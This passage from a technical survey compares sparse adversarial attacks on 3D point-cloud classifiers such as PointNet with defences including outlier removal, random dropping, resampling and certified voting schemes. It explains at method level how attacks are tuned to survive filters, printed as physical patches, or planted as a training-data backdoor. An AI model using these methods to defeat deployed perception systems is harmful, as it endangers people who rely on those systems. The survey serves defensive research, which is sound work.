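Farthest point sampling, which PointNet++ uses to select points, favours outliers because each new pick is the point farthest from the earlier ones. Suppose five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attacker adds a stray point at 10. If sampling starts at 0, it picks the stray point next and then the point at 4. Wherever sampling starts, the stray point is among the first two picks. Choosing three of the six points at random would include it only half the time.

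The same holds for a whole cloud. When sampling stops, let $r$ be the largest distance from any unpicked point to its nearest picked point. A point more than $r$ from every other point must have been picked, because otherwise its distance to the nearest picked point would exceed $r$. If sampling keeps 512 of 1,024 points scattered over a sphere of radius 1, $r$ is roughly 0.1. The single-point attack on PointNet moved its point by at least 0.845 on average, so sampling would almost always keep that point. Sampling does not favor a point 0.02 from the surface in this way.

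This makes farthest point sampling a poor defence against distant points unless a filter removes them first. The sampling can still disrupt an attack by changing which benign points remain. Most of Tan and Kotthaus's single-point attacks on PointNet++ failed when the sampling started at a different point. The moved point was usually so far away that the sampling would still select it, so the attacks probably failed because the other selected points had changed.

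### How earlier sparse attacks fare

Shi and colleagues compared RDPA with several earlier attacks under random dropping and outlier removal, using Zhou and colleagues' settings. Al-Adv (2023) moves points within a single salient region. These are the success rates on PointNet with ModelNet40:

| Attack | Points changed | No defence | Random dropping | Outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 38 | 89.41% | 17.60% | 13.77% |
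| Al-Adv | 41 | 92.35% | 50.32% | 16.73% |
| Wicker and Kwiatkowska's deletion attack | 201 | 38.35% | 24.57% | 11.06% |
| Deleting 200 critical points | 200 | 38.50% | 50.90% | 39.23% |
| Deleting 200 high-saliency points | 200 | 62.87% | 65.72% | 60.39% |

The paper's introduction gives 3.77% for Kim and colleagues' attack after outlier removal. This is probably a misprint, since both the table and the discussion of the results give 13.77%.

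The defences may have caused some of the remaining successes. Zhou and colleagues' PointNet mislabelled 17.0% of clean objects after random dropping and 13.5% after outlier removal, almost the same as the rates for Kim and colleagues' attack. If Shi and colleagues counted every wrong label as a success, the attack had almost no effect after either defence. The 11.06% in the third row suggests that they excluded objects PointNet already mislabelled, though a more accurate PointNet could also explain it. Even with those objects excluded, the defences would cause some new errors. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, dropping lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and outlier removal by 1.8. The attack therefore probably accounts for no more than about 12 percentage points of the success rate under either defence.

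The filter does not have to find every adversarial point to have this effect. In this test, the moved points in Kim and colleagues' attack were at most 0.0201 from the original cloud on average, less than the usual gap between neighbours, so outlier removal probably misses some of them. But an attack with almost no margin can fail after losing only a few points. Shi and colleagues also note that the moved points in Kim and colleagues' attack are scattered, so when a defence deletes them, nearby original points can outline the shape again.

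Al-Adv does much better under random dropping. Its points are concentrated in one region, so the surviving half can still deform that region. It also moves points further, with a Hausdorff distance of 0.0482, which probably explains why outlier removal stops it almost as often as it stops Kim and colleagues' attack.

Deletion attacks leave no adversarial points for a defence to find. If an attacker has already deleted 200 of 1,024 points, dropping another 500 leaves only 324 and may remove benign points that had replaced the lost maxima. *APC* reports that, on ScanObjectNN objects with background, dropping points lowered DGCNN's accuracy under a 200-point deletion attack from 68.6% to 41.6%, but PointNet's only from 47.1% to 46.4%.

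Wicker and Kwiatkowska's attack is an exception, because its success rate falls under both defences. Their algorithm restores any points it did not need to delete, which leaves the cloud close to the boundary between two classes. Further deletions by a defence can push it back across. The attacks that always delete 200 points can move the cloud well past that boundary.

### SPGA's 87.5%

In their 2022 paper on SPGA, Shi and colleagues report much higher success rates under outlier removal, with 87.5% on PointNet and between 84.3% and 86.9% on seven other classifiers. They attribute this to the changed points staying close to the surface and creating no large outliers. Staying close to the surface plausibly helps, but VSA kept 100 added points within 0.05 of the cloud and reached only 31.8%.

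The filter's settings could explain much of the gap. Shi and colleagues report neither the number of neighbours nor the threshold, and a high threshold would delete few adversarial points. A wide margin in their misclassification loss would also help the attack succeed after some points are removed, but they do not report the margin either.

In Shi and colleagues' table, the attack that comes closest to SPGA's results is ASP, their name for Liu and colleagues' 2020 attacks, at 86.8% on PointNet. All six ASP figures for PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN equal the best result in Liu and colleagues' own table for the same network and defence. These results come from two attacks, adversarial sticks and adversarial sinks. Shi and colleagues probably copied the figures. If so, their table compares SPGA on 2,048-point clouds with the best of several attacks on 1,024-point clouds.

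The version of SPGA that deletes points reached an 85.3% success rate under outlier removal. In Zhou and colleagues' test, deleting 100 high-saliency points from a cloud half the size left PointNet with 60.0% accuracy after the same kind of filtering. If SPGA deleted about 90 points, as the paper's accuracy curve suggests, it would be far stronger than the saliency attack even though it deleted a smaller share of the cloud. Without the filter's settings or the distances that points moved, the 87.5% result is weak evidence that sparse attacks can survive outlier removal.

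### Recent defences and their cost

Outlier removal is still a strong baseline on some classifiers. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, tested it on five networks with 2,048 points per object, using Zhou and colleagues' settings. Their sparse attack adds 100 points and moves them to increase the loss. The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40:

| Network | Clean, no filter | Clean, filter | 100 points added, no filter | 100 points added, filter |
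|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.95% | 89.91% | 11.59% | 81.32% |
| PointNet++ | 91.25% | 89.91% | 16.49% | 79.13% |
| DGCNN | 91.41% | 88.70% | 25.69% | 70.42% |
| CurveNet | 90.32% | 89.30% | 0.41% | 43.15% |
| PointMLP | 89.67% | 87.40% | 6.28% | 74.39% |

On clean objects, the filter barely lowers PointNet's accuracy but lowers DGCNN's by 2.7 percentage points. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, the drop is about 4 percentage points for DGCNN and PointMLP. CurveNet, which groups points into curves, still mislabels more than half of the attacked ModelNet40 objects after filtering.

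Alonso and colleagues' method, MAPR, changes the training instead. It gives the network extra measurements of each point's surroundings, such as estimated curvature, and penalises predictions that change after a small rotation and slight random noise. Without a filter, MAPR raised PointMLP's accuracy on the clouds with 100 added points from 6.28% to 84.44%, and its clean accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. But with outlier removal, a MAPR-trained PointNet scored 70.10% on these clouds, while an ordinary PointNet with the same filter scored 81.32%. On ScanObjectNN, MAPR lowered PointNet++'s clean accuracy by almost 5 percentage points.

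*PWAVEP*, the defence by Li and colleagues, deletes far fewer points. It gives each point a risk score based on the classifier's gradients and how unusual the point's distance from its neighbours is. It then deletes the riskiest 1% of points and smooths the positions of the next 9%. In a cloud of 1,024 points, it deletes about 10 and smooths about 92, so it must rely largely on smoothing against an attack that changes 36 points. Against an attack that adds points, PWAVEP raised PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 from 2.31% to 91.06% and DGCNN's from 0.28% to 87.25%. Accuracy on clean objects fell by about 1 percentage point. The other attacks in the study were mostly dense, so the results provide little evidence of how well the defence works against attacks that move only a few points.

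Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *3D-ANC*, argue that preprocessing is inadequate against attacks that leave few outliers. They replace the classifier's final layer with one whose class directions are as far apart as possible. For $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two directions is $-1/(K-1)$, or about −0.026 for ModelNet40. This raised DGCNN's accuracy under attack from 27.2% to 80.9%, compared with 46.9% for the best rival defence. Fixing the layer can reduce accuracy on clean objects because ModelNet40's classes are unbalanced, with about 900 chairs but less than a tenth as many bowls. Huang and colleagues therefore let the whole set of directions rotate during training.

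*APC* trains a defence network on clean and attacked clouds to counteract adversarial changes before classification. On ScanObjectNN objects with background, the network raised PointNet's accuracy against 100 added points from 0% to 79.0%, only slightly above the 76.5% for outlier removal. Against 200 deleted points, accuracy was 62.1% with the network, 51.6% with DUP-Net and 47.3% with outlier removal.

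## Attacks built to survive filtering and resampling

Most of the attacks in these filtering tests were designed without accounting for the filters. An attacker who knows that a program drops, filters or resamples points can include that step in the optimisation. This affects which points are worth moving and how far they must move.

### What a defence has to withstand

If a filter stops an attack designed against the undefended classifier, the test shows only that this attack depended on something the filter removes. Other perturbations of the same size might still fool the classifier. A claim of robustness covers every attack within a budget, so testing it requires an adaptive attack, which searches for perturbations that still work after filtering.

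DUP-Net, which combines outlier removal and upsampling, restored most of the correct labels on clouds with moved points. Zhou and colleagues argued that it would also hinder further attacks because it is not differentiable. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (2020) then attacked the defence and the classifier together and reached a 100% success rate. It concludes that such input transformations cannot make a classifier truly robust. The attack was dense, so the result does not show how many points an adaptive attack needs.

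Outlier removal either keeps or deletes each point, and this choice has no useful gradient. This is only a small obstacle for an attacker, because the points that are kept pass through unchanged. The attacker can run the filter, note which points remain and calculate their gradients as if the selection were fixed. The upsampling stage is a neural network, so the attacker can calculate its gradients in the usual way.

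### Averaging over random resamplings

Random dropping deletes different points each time, so an attack that works on one draw may fail on the next. The usual solution is to minimise the average loss over random draws, a method known as expectation over transformation:

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_T\big[f(T(P+\delta))\big]+\lambda\,D(P,P+\delta)$$

Here $T$ is a random resampling and $f$ is the misclassification loss. At each step, the attacker draws several resamplings, calculates the loss for each and averages the gradients. A step with ten draws takes about ten times as much computation as a step with one.

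Averaging the attack's loss over random point dropping makes it useful to move more points than are needed to fool the classifier. Suppose one moved point is enough, and the loss is 2 if that point is dropped and 0 otherwise. Without dropping, a second point with the same effect does not reduce the loss. When 500 of 1,024 points are dropped at random, the second point lowers the average loss because it can still fool the classifier if the first is dropped.

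| Interchangeable points | Chance that all are deleted | Average loss | Reduction from the last point added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.8% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 23.8% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 11.6% | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 5.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 |

If each point carries a penalty of 0.15, as in Kim and colleagues' attack, the third point is worth adding but the fourth is not. The attack would need seven points to succeed in 99% of draws. Surviving random dropping therefore uses some of the point budget.

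The attacker also has to test the finished cloud on new draws. A cloud that works in only 80% of draws still has an 11% chance of passing ten in a row.

Outlier removal always deletes the same points from a given cloud, so an attacker does not need to average over repeated runs of the filter. The attacker can run the filter during the optimisation or penalise the points it would delete.

### How RDPA chooses its points

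Shi and colleagues published RDPA (real-time distributed-concentrated penetration attack) in 2025. It penalises points that a filter would delete, and moves 36 of 1,024 points. They describe it as the first sparse attack designed to get past defences, though they cite a 2020 attack on outlier removal that they do not class as sparse.

They argue that the attacked points should lie in several small regions. A filter can easily undo changes to scattered points, such as those in Kim and colleagues' attack, while changes confined to one region visibly damage the object.

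To choose the points, RDPA finds the 30 nearest neighbours of each point and calculates the covariance matrix of their coordinates. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\lambda_3$ of this matrix measure how widely the neighbours spread in three perpendicular directions. The score is

$$s=\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2+(\lambda_1-\lambda_3)^2+(\lambda_2-\lambda_3)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\lambda_3^2+\epsilon}\ \lambda_1^2$$

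with $\epsilon=1$. The attack selects the 36 points with the highest scores. These are the scores for four simple neighbourhoods:

| Neighbourhood | Eigenvalues | Score, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spread in all directions | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0 |
| Flat patch | 0.03, 0.03, 0 | 1.6 |
| Thin rod | 0.06, 0, 0 | 26 |
| Flat patch, twice as wide | 0.12, 0.12, 0 | 403 |

The constant $\epsilon$ is meant to prevent division by zero, but it is far larger than the squared eigenvalues, so the division has almost no effect. The score therefore depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood, and doubling the width of a flat one raises the score about 250-fold. In an evenly sampled cloud, the 30 nearest neighbours reach furthest along thin parts and edges, so a point on the straight edge of a flat sheet scores about 13 times as high as one in the middle.

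Nearby points share most of their 30 neighbours, so their scores are similar and the highest-scoring points gather in small regions. With only five neighbours per point, the selected points scatter along the object's outline.

Shi and colleagues also tried using all 1,024 points as the neighbourhood, expecting this to gather the selected points in one region. But the formula then gives every point the same covariance matrix and the same score, so rounding errors or the order of the points would decide the selection. This version still fooled PointNet on 92.16% of objects without a defence and 78.34% after outlier removal, compared with 93.52% and 81.39% for 30 neighbours. The covariance score may therefore add only one to three percentage points over an arbitrary choice. Even that difference could be variation between training runs, since using 35 neighbours instead of 30 lowered the success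 rate after outlier removal to 76.81%.

### Moving the points without leaving strays

A trained network, the "disruptor", calculates the new positions. One part of it summarises the whole cloud, another processes the 36 selected points, and a decoder combines the results. Training minimises

$$L_{mis}+5\,L_{dis}+50\,L_{msp}$$

where $L_{mis}$ is an untargeted misclassification loss and $L_{dis}$ is the two-way Hausdorff distance. The last term penalises stray points:

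$$L_{msp}=\frac1N\sum_n\ \sum_{i:\ d_{i,n}>\bar d_n+\sigma_n}d_{i,n}$$

Here $N$ is the number of points, and $d_{i,n}$, $\bar d_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the neighbour distances, mean and standard deviation from outlier removal, calculated with $n$ neighbours. The loss uses three neighbourhood sizes, the smallest being two points. If all 36 moved points had an average neighbour distance of 0.1 at each size, they would add about 0.53 to the objective. A Hausdorff distance of 0.0953, RDPA's average on ModelNet40, adds 0.48, so the two penalties have similar weight.

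RDPA was trained against almost the same outlier rule that Shi and colleagues used to test it. The smallest neighbourhood in its loss and the test filter both use two neighbours, with a threshold of 1.0 standard deviations in the loss and 1.1 in the filter. Shi and colleagues report no results for other filter settings.

Gathering the points also helps them pass a filter that checks only two neighbours. Suppose three moved points lie 0.5 from the object but 0.03 from one another. Each has an average neighbour distance of 0.03, so the filter keeps them as ordinary surface. A filter that checks ten neighbours would also include distant points on the object in the average, and would delete all three. RDPA's points stay much closer to the object than in this example, and the larger neighbourhoods in its loss discourage small detached groups, so it might also do well against a filter that checks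 more neighbours.

Once trained, the network takes about 0.03 seconds per object, including the scoring, compared with 15.21 seconds for Kim and colleagues' attack. The 0.03 seconds excludes RDPA's 400 passes through the training data. Shi and colleagues also report a speed of 2,000 clouds per second. That would require processing many clouds at once, since processing them one at a time at 0.03 seconds each gives only about 33 per second.

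### Results under the two filters

The table shows RDPA's success rates against PointNet on ModelNet40, along with versions that lack one component:

| Version | No defence | Random dropping | Outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RDPA | 93.52% | 89.58% | 81.39% |
| No stray-point loss | 95.41% | 87.45% | 57.44% |
| Saliency ranking instead of the covariance score | 90.32% | 83.33% | 76.93% |
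| No summary of the whole cloud | 79.92% | 76.89% | 63.88% |

On ScanObjectNN, the full attack did slightly better, at 95.15%, 90.80% and 85.41%.

The stray-point loss lowers RDPA's success rate by about 2 percentage points when there is no defense and raises it by 24 points after outlier removal. Even without this loss, RDPA succeeds four times as often after outlier removal as Kim and colleagues' attack, whose success rate drops to 13.77%, so much of RDPA's resistance must come from something else.

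A larger margin is one likely source of RDPA's robustness. Kim and colleagues' clouds tend to lie just across the class boundary. RDPA's network processes thousands of objects in a single pass and can't place each cloud exactly at the boundary, so many probably end up well past it. A margin would also explain why random dropping lowers RDPA's success rate by only 4 percentage points, even though none of its three loss terms involves dropping.

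RDPA also makes larger changes than Kim and colleagues' attack. Its average Hausdorff distance is 0.0953, compared with 0.0201, and its Chamfer distance is 0.0019, compared with 0.0002. If the Chamfer distance is a plain one-way average, RDPA's moved points end up about 0.054 from the original cloud on average, and Kim and colleagues' about 0.005. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference in survival to the other attacks' repeated queries to the classifier. That may be part of the reason, but RDPA's longer moves probably also help it survive the defences. A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same distance budget and require Kim and colleagues' attack to reach a margin.

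RDPA's success rate peaks at 36 points, falls as the budget grows, and recovers slightly beyond 128. An ideal attack would never do worse with a larger budget, because it could leave the extra points in place. The decline must come from RDPA's selection rule or training, so 36 is the best setting for this method but not necessarily the smallest number of points that could survive the filters.

### When dropping points helps the attack

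Shi and colleagues also tested the clouds made to attack PointNet on four other networks. Random dropping roughly doubled RDPA's success rate on three of them and more than tripled it on DGCNN. The last column estimates how much of the increase comes from the missing points alone.

| Network | No defence | Random dropping | Increase (points) | Estimated effect of missing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
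| PointNet++ | 23.68% | 47.71% | 24.0 | 14.5 |
| DGCNN | 15.58% | 54.94% | 39.4 | 23.5 |
| CurveNet | 19.65% | 46.07% | 26.4 | 16.1 |
| PCT | 27.05% | 52.04% | 25.0 | 7.7 |

The estimate uses Al-Adv, the attack on a single salient region, as a rough control. Without a defence, fewer than 3% of its clouds fooled these networks, so nearly all the errors that appear after dropping should come from the missing points. On PointNet++, dropping raised Al-Adv's success rate from 2.53% to 21.06%, so about 19% of the correct labels became wrong. Applying the same share to the 76.32% of RDPA clouds that PointNet++ had labelled correctly gives an estimated 14.5 percentage points of added errors from the missing points.

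By this estimate, the missing points alone explain about 60% of the increase on the first three networks and 30% on PCT. RDPA may cause the rest by leaving many clouds so close to a decision boundary that losing points changes the label. Al-Adv may do the same to a lesser degree, in which case the estimate overstates the damage from dropping points. Dropping 500 points from unattacked objects would measure that damage directly.

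Shi and colleagues conclude that random dropping is unsuitable against attacks generated on another network. This is reasonable whichever cause is the main one, at least for networks trained only on full clouds. Outlier removal, by contrast, lowered RDPA's success rate to 21.06% on PointNet++ and 16.54% on PCT, and raised it by only about 1 percentage point on CurveNet.

### Resampling before every attack step

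Printing an attacked object and scanning it again is a more severe form of resampling, because the scanner records a new set of points. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (2021) describes tests that imitated this by reconstructing a surface from the attacked cloud and sampling new points from it. In most cases, success rates fell from 100% to under 10%.

*Hide in Thicket* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2024) identifies three effects that disappear in this process: stray points, points that slide along the surface without changing its shape, and rotations or shifts that happen to confuse the classifier. Its attack, HiT-ADV, tries to remove these effects during optimisation so that only changes of shape can lower the loss.

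Before each attack step, the program adds points to the cloud and looks for the rotation, scaling and shift that hinder the attack most:

$$\tilde T=\arg\max_T\ f(T(P'))$$

The step then changes the object to lower the loss under $\tilde T$. Farthest point sampling later reduces the cloud to its original size. Because the set of points keeps changing, the attack gains little from the exact position of any one point. Lou and colleagues call this benign resampling.

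HiT-ADV works on the rotation or shift with the highest loss instead of averaging the loss over random draws. If the loss is 0 under two rotations and 3 under a third, the average is 1, and an averaging attack may accept an occasional failure. HiT-ADV would work on the third rotation.

HiT-ADV deforms whole regions. It favours centres that have high saliency and lie where the curvature varies strongly, because people are less likely to notice changes on a complicated surface. For centres $c_i$ with displacements $\delta_i$, each point $p_j$ moves to

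$$p'_j=p_j+\frac{\sum_i w_{ij}\,\delta_i}{\sum_i w_{ij}},\qquad w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert c_i-p_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

HiT-ADV is a dense attack because it divides by the sum of the weights, so even distant points move. For example, say one centre moves by 0.1 and another stays still, and their weights at some point are 0.02 and 0.01. The point moves by 0.067, although both weights are small.

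Its deformations survive filtering well. These are success rates on PointNet with ModelNet40, where the KNN attack penalises points that lie far from their neighbours and AOF works on the cloud's spatial frequencies:

| Attack | No defence | Random dropping | Outlier removal | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiT-ADV | 100% | 84.95% | 87.86% | 72.27% |
| KNN | 99.68% | 84.72% | 28.21% | 21.27% |
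| AOF | 100% | 73.82% | 86.20% | 63.27% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 100% | 24.28% | 24.25% | 14.03% |

KNN nearly matches HiT-ADV under random dropping, and AOF nearly matches it under outlier removal, but neither does as well as HiT-ADV across all three defences. Lou and colleagues generated all of these clouds by attacking undefended classifiers, and introduced benign resampling for their physical test. The table therefore mainly shows how well a change of shape survives filtering, and gives little evidence about the value of resampling during the attack.

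For the physical test, they reconstructed a surface from the attacked cloud, printed it and scanned the print. They show scanned examples that fooled the classifier, but they give no success rate for printed objects.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, criticise HiT-ADV's deformations as unnatural. Their attack encloses the object in a mesh of triangles and moves the corners of the mesh, and the object's points move with them. This attack also changes the object's shape without limiting how many points move.

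### Isotropic resampling

*Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, a 2026 conference paper, uses resampling as the attack itself. Its method, UAtt3D, approximates the object's surface and uses sampling rays to spread the points evenly (isotropically). It then fine-tunes the new cloud to fool the classifier. The attack is dense because it moves most of the points, but it can keep the object's shape largely intact.

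On PointNet++, UAtt3D's average Hausdorff distance was 0.0226, compared with 0.210 for HiT-ADV and between 0.058 and 0.072 for three other attacks. When survey participants chose the best-looking of four clouds, they picked UAtt3D's in 1,419 of 1,760 cases, or 81%. Unmodified clouds were chosen in 19% of the cases in which they appeared, and HiT-ADV's in 3%. Participants judged the clouds' quality, not whether they had been tampered with, so the survey does not show that the attack would go undetected. A program could, for example, look for clouds that are unusually even.

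The supplement to *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* also tests four kinds of resampling, but on a backdoor version of the attack. This version contaminates the training data so that the network learns to associate evenly spread points with a chosen label. The backdoor still worked at least 93% of the time in seven of eight tests and 66% in the eighth, where upsampling added midpoints to clouds for PointNet++. A classifier trained on clean data has not learned this association, so these results do not establish whether the ordinary attack survives resampling. By Lou and colleagues' reasoning, a physical rescan should remove much of the ordinary attack's effect, because the scanner would replace the evenly spread points with its own.

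### SCP's printed patches

If the points altered by a sparse attack lie close together, a single attached object could reproduce the change physically. *Less Is More* tests this with SCP, the attack that selects points by their joint curvature, restricting the selection to neighbouring points. Tang, Hao and colleagues printed the altered region as a patch, attached it to a printed copy of the clean object, and scanned and resampled the result. PointNet classified the scans of the clean objects correctly but misclassified those of the patched objects.

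The point budget isn't meaningful here because a new scan changes the position of every point, including those on untouched parts of the object, and the scanner determines how many fall on the patch. The patch's area is a better measure. If 34 of 1,024 evenly spread points fall on the patch, it covers about 3% of the surface. The scanned points also won't match the exact positions that SCP calculated, so the patch's success must depend on its shape.

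*Less Is More* describes the misclassification as consistent, but supports this only with the examples in one figure. It does not report how many objects Tang and colleagues printed, how they chose them, or how often the attack succeeded. The choice of objects matters because some earlier physical tests printed only objects that had already fooled the classifier in a simulated rescan, as *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* notes. Tang and colleagues also report no test with an ordinary patch of the same size in the same place. PointNet might mislabel some objects with any lump attached, whatever its shape.

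## Guarantees against any change to a limited number of points

When an attack fails against a defence, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for a single object by proving that changing up to $r$ points cannot alter the predicted label, wherever those points end up. The guarantee therefore assumes a limit on the attacker's point budget but not on the distance budget.

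The usual way to prove that a classification withstands any change to $r$ points is to classify many small parts of the cloud and combine the predictions by vote. With many votes, one can calculate how much changing $r$ points could shift the result. Random dropping, by contrast, classifies a single thinned cloud, which may contain adversarial points.

For an original cloud $P$ and an altered cloud $P'$, the number of changed points is

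$$\max(|P|,|P'|)-|P\cap P'|$$

Moving, adding or deleting one point each counts as one change. Moving ten points and adding five counts as 15.

Certified accuracy at $r$ is the share of test objects that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof covers at least $r$ changes. No attack within that budget can push accuracy below this figure, whereas accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A wrong label can also have a certificate, because the proof shows only that the label cannot change.

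### PointGuard

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) proposed the first method with such a guarantee for added, deleted and moved points. It draws many random subsamples of $k$ points from a cloud of $n$, classifies each one and returns the most common label. The method works with any classifier, but does much better with one trained on subsamples.

If an attacker moves $r$ points, the share of subsamples that contain only benign points is

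$$q=\frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For 1,024 points, 36 of them moved, and subsamples of 16, this is

$$\frac{988}{1024}\times\frac{987}{1023}\times\dots\times\frac{973}{1009}\approx0.56$$

So 56% of the subsamples are untouched and vote as before. In the worst case, the other 44% all voted for the winning label and now switch to the runner-up. If $p_y$ and $p_e$ are the original vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, the label is safe when

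$$p_y-(1-q)>p_e+(1-q)$$

The winner therefore needs a lead of more than $2(1-q)$, or about 88 percentage points in this example. A vote of 95% to 5% passes, but one of 93% to 7% fails. A majority of benign subsamples is not enough, because some may be misclassified even without an attack.

The required lead is smaller for other changes, at about 75 percentage points for 36 added points and 44 for 36 deleted ones. Deletion is the weakest attack because it only removes subsamples from the vote, and the attacker cannot decide what the remaining ones contain.

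Liu and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight. For any larger number of changes, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its label or produce a tie. That classifier may be very different from the one in use, so a missing certificate does not mean an attack exists. A stronger guarantee would need more information about the classifier than its votes.

### Subsample size and sampling error

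Smaller subsamples are less likely to contain a changed point, but they show less of the object. The table applies the formulas to a cloud of 1,024 points. The last column assumes that the classifier gives all 10,000 subsamples the same label.

| Points per subsample | Benign subsamples when 36 points move | Most moved points PointGuard can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 84 |
| 16 | 56% | 42 |
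| 32 | 31% | 21 |
| 64 | 9% | 10 |

Only the first two subsample sizes could ever certify robustness to 36 moved points, and at those sizes a classifier would have to recognise a chair from 16 points or fewer. In the experiments, smaller subsamples lowered accuracy on unattacked objects, but certified accuracy fell more slowly as more points were changed.

A cloud of 2,048 points has about $4\times10^{39}$ subsamples of 16, too many for PointGuard to count every vote, so it draws 10,000. From these it calculates a lower bound for the winner's share and an upper bound for the runner-up's. If the bounds overlap, it gives no answer. Liu and colleagues capped the probability that these bounds are wrong at 0.0001, so on average no more than one certificate in 10,000 should be invalid because of sampling.

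More draws let the method certify more points. With 40 classes, 100 unanimous votes prove only that the winner's true share is at least 87.9%, which certifies 29 moved points in the 1,024-point example. With 1,000 unanimous votes, the bound rises to 98.7% and the certificate to 41 points. With 10,000, they rise to 99.9% and 42 points, so further draws would add almost nothing.

### PointCert

*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the sampling error by splitting the cloud with a fixed rule. It writes each point's coordinates as a string and applies MD5, a hash function that turns any string into a large number. The number looks random but is always the same for the same string. Its remainder after division by $m$ determines which of $m$ parts the point belongs to. *PointCert* then classifies every non-empty part and takes the most common label.

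The rule assigns each point to a part by its coordinates because a point cloud has no fixed order. It ignores all other points, so changing one point never moves another to a different part. Adding or deleting a point therefore affects one part, while moving a point can affect both the part it leaves and the part it joins.

Each affected part can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If $M_y$ and $M_e$ are the vote counts of the winner and the runner-up, and a change affects up to $\tau$ parts, the certified number of points is

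$$\left\lfloor\frac{M_y-M_e}{2\tau}\right\rfloor$$

Ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed list, so the lead counts as one vote smaller if the runner-up would win a tie. Suppose 320 of 400 parts vote for "chair", 40 vote for "stool", and "chair" wins ties:

| Change | Parts affected per point | Lead lost per point | Certified points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added or deleted | 1 | 2 votes | 140 |
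| Moved | 2 | 4 votes | 70 |

After 140 additions, the vote could be 180 to 180, which "chair" still wins. One more addition could change the label.

MD5 is public, so an attacker can shift a point by a tiny amount until the hash assigns it to a chosen part. The proof allows for this, but not for preprocessing that lets one point affect the rest. If a program first rescales the cloud to fit a unit ball, a single distant point changes every coordinate and could reassign every point. Such steps have to be applied to each part separately, after the split.

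Because even the smallest move counts as a change, neither PointCert nor PointGuard guarantees anything against a dense attack.

A fixed rule for choosing subsamples does not help if they can all change at once. When Zhang and colleagues made PointGuard deterministic by fixing its random number generator, certified accuracy was low because one added point could, in the worst case, affect every subsample.

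PointCert works best when the classifier is trained on the same kind of small parts it will classify. For customers who receive a classifier trained only on full clouds, Zhang and colleagues add a second network that fills in each part's missing surface before classification. This certified more objects than classifying the parts directly, but fewer than retraining the classifier on them.

### Certified accuracy

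Both papers show accuracy on unattacked objects only as curves, without printed values. A lower bound follows from the certified results, because an object that keeps its correct label under every permitted change is also correct without one. These are the results for ModelNet40, with PointNet casting the votes:

| Method | Points per cloud | Permitted change | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
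|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 30 moved | 69.7% | At least 73.4% |
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 50 deleted | 73.4% | At least 73.4% |
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 100 deleted | 64.3% | At least 73.4% |
| PointGuard | 2,048 | 150 deleted | 53.5% | At least 73.4% |
| PointCert | About 10,000 | 50 changed in any way | 79% | At least 79% |

Liu and colleagues report that PointGuard is slightly less accurate than an undefended PointNet on unattacked point clouds. When an existing attack moved 30 points, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 0%.

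A comparison of PointGuard with DUP-Net lists DUP-Net's accuracy as 67.7% after 100 deletions, but in DUP-Net's own table that figure is for upsampling without outlier removal. The full defence scored 64.3%, the same as PointGuard's certified accuracy, although DUP-Net's clouds had only 1,024 points, so 100 deletions removed a larger share of each cloud. PointGuard's accuracy is guaranteed for any choice of 100 deleted points, whereas DUP-Net's was measured against one attack.

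Zhang and colleagues compared the two voting methods, PointCert and PointGuard, on clouds of 10,000 points. They split each cloud into 400 parts of about 25 points for PointCert, and chose subsamples of 256 points for PointGuard so that the two methods had similar accuracy on unaltered clouds. With 50 changed points, PointCert certified 79% of objects and PointGuard certified none.

PointGuard's zero follows from the subsample size. With 256 points per subsample, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 26 moved points. The gap depends on the share of votes each changed point affects, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it to each changed point appearing in many subsamples. A point belongs to 0.25% of all 25-point subsamples, the same share of the vote as one part out of 400.

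According to the formulas, PointGuard requires a smaller lead than PointCert when its subsamples are the same size as PointCert's parts. With 25 points in each, certifying 50 moved points requires a lead of about 24 percentage points for PointGuard and 50 percentage points for PointCert. Most of the difference arises because a moved point can affect two of PointCert's parts.

When Zhang and colleagues tried smaller subsamples, PointGuard tolerated more changes, but its clean accuracy was much lower than PointCert's. They attribute this gap to error in estimating vote shares. With 10,000 votes, that error is at most about 2.3 percentage points per share, so it probably explains little of the gap. Random subsamples of 25 points should also be about as easy to classify as parts of 25 points chosen by MD5. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that disjoint parts certify more points.

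PointCert's certificates have no probability of error. It also needs 400 small classifications per object instead of 10,000, and running them takes less than 0.51 seconds.

### Certified counts and attack counts

SCP, the attack that selects points by their joint curvature, moved 34 to 62 points to fool undefended classifiers. PointGuard's certificate covers 30 points and PointCert's covers 50, which are similar counts but smaller shares of the cloud. SCP moved 3.3% to 6.1% of the 1,024 points in each cloud, while PointGuard's certificate covers 1.5% of 2,048 points and PointCert's covers 0.5% of about 10,000.

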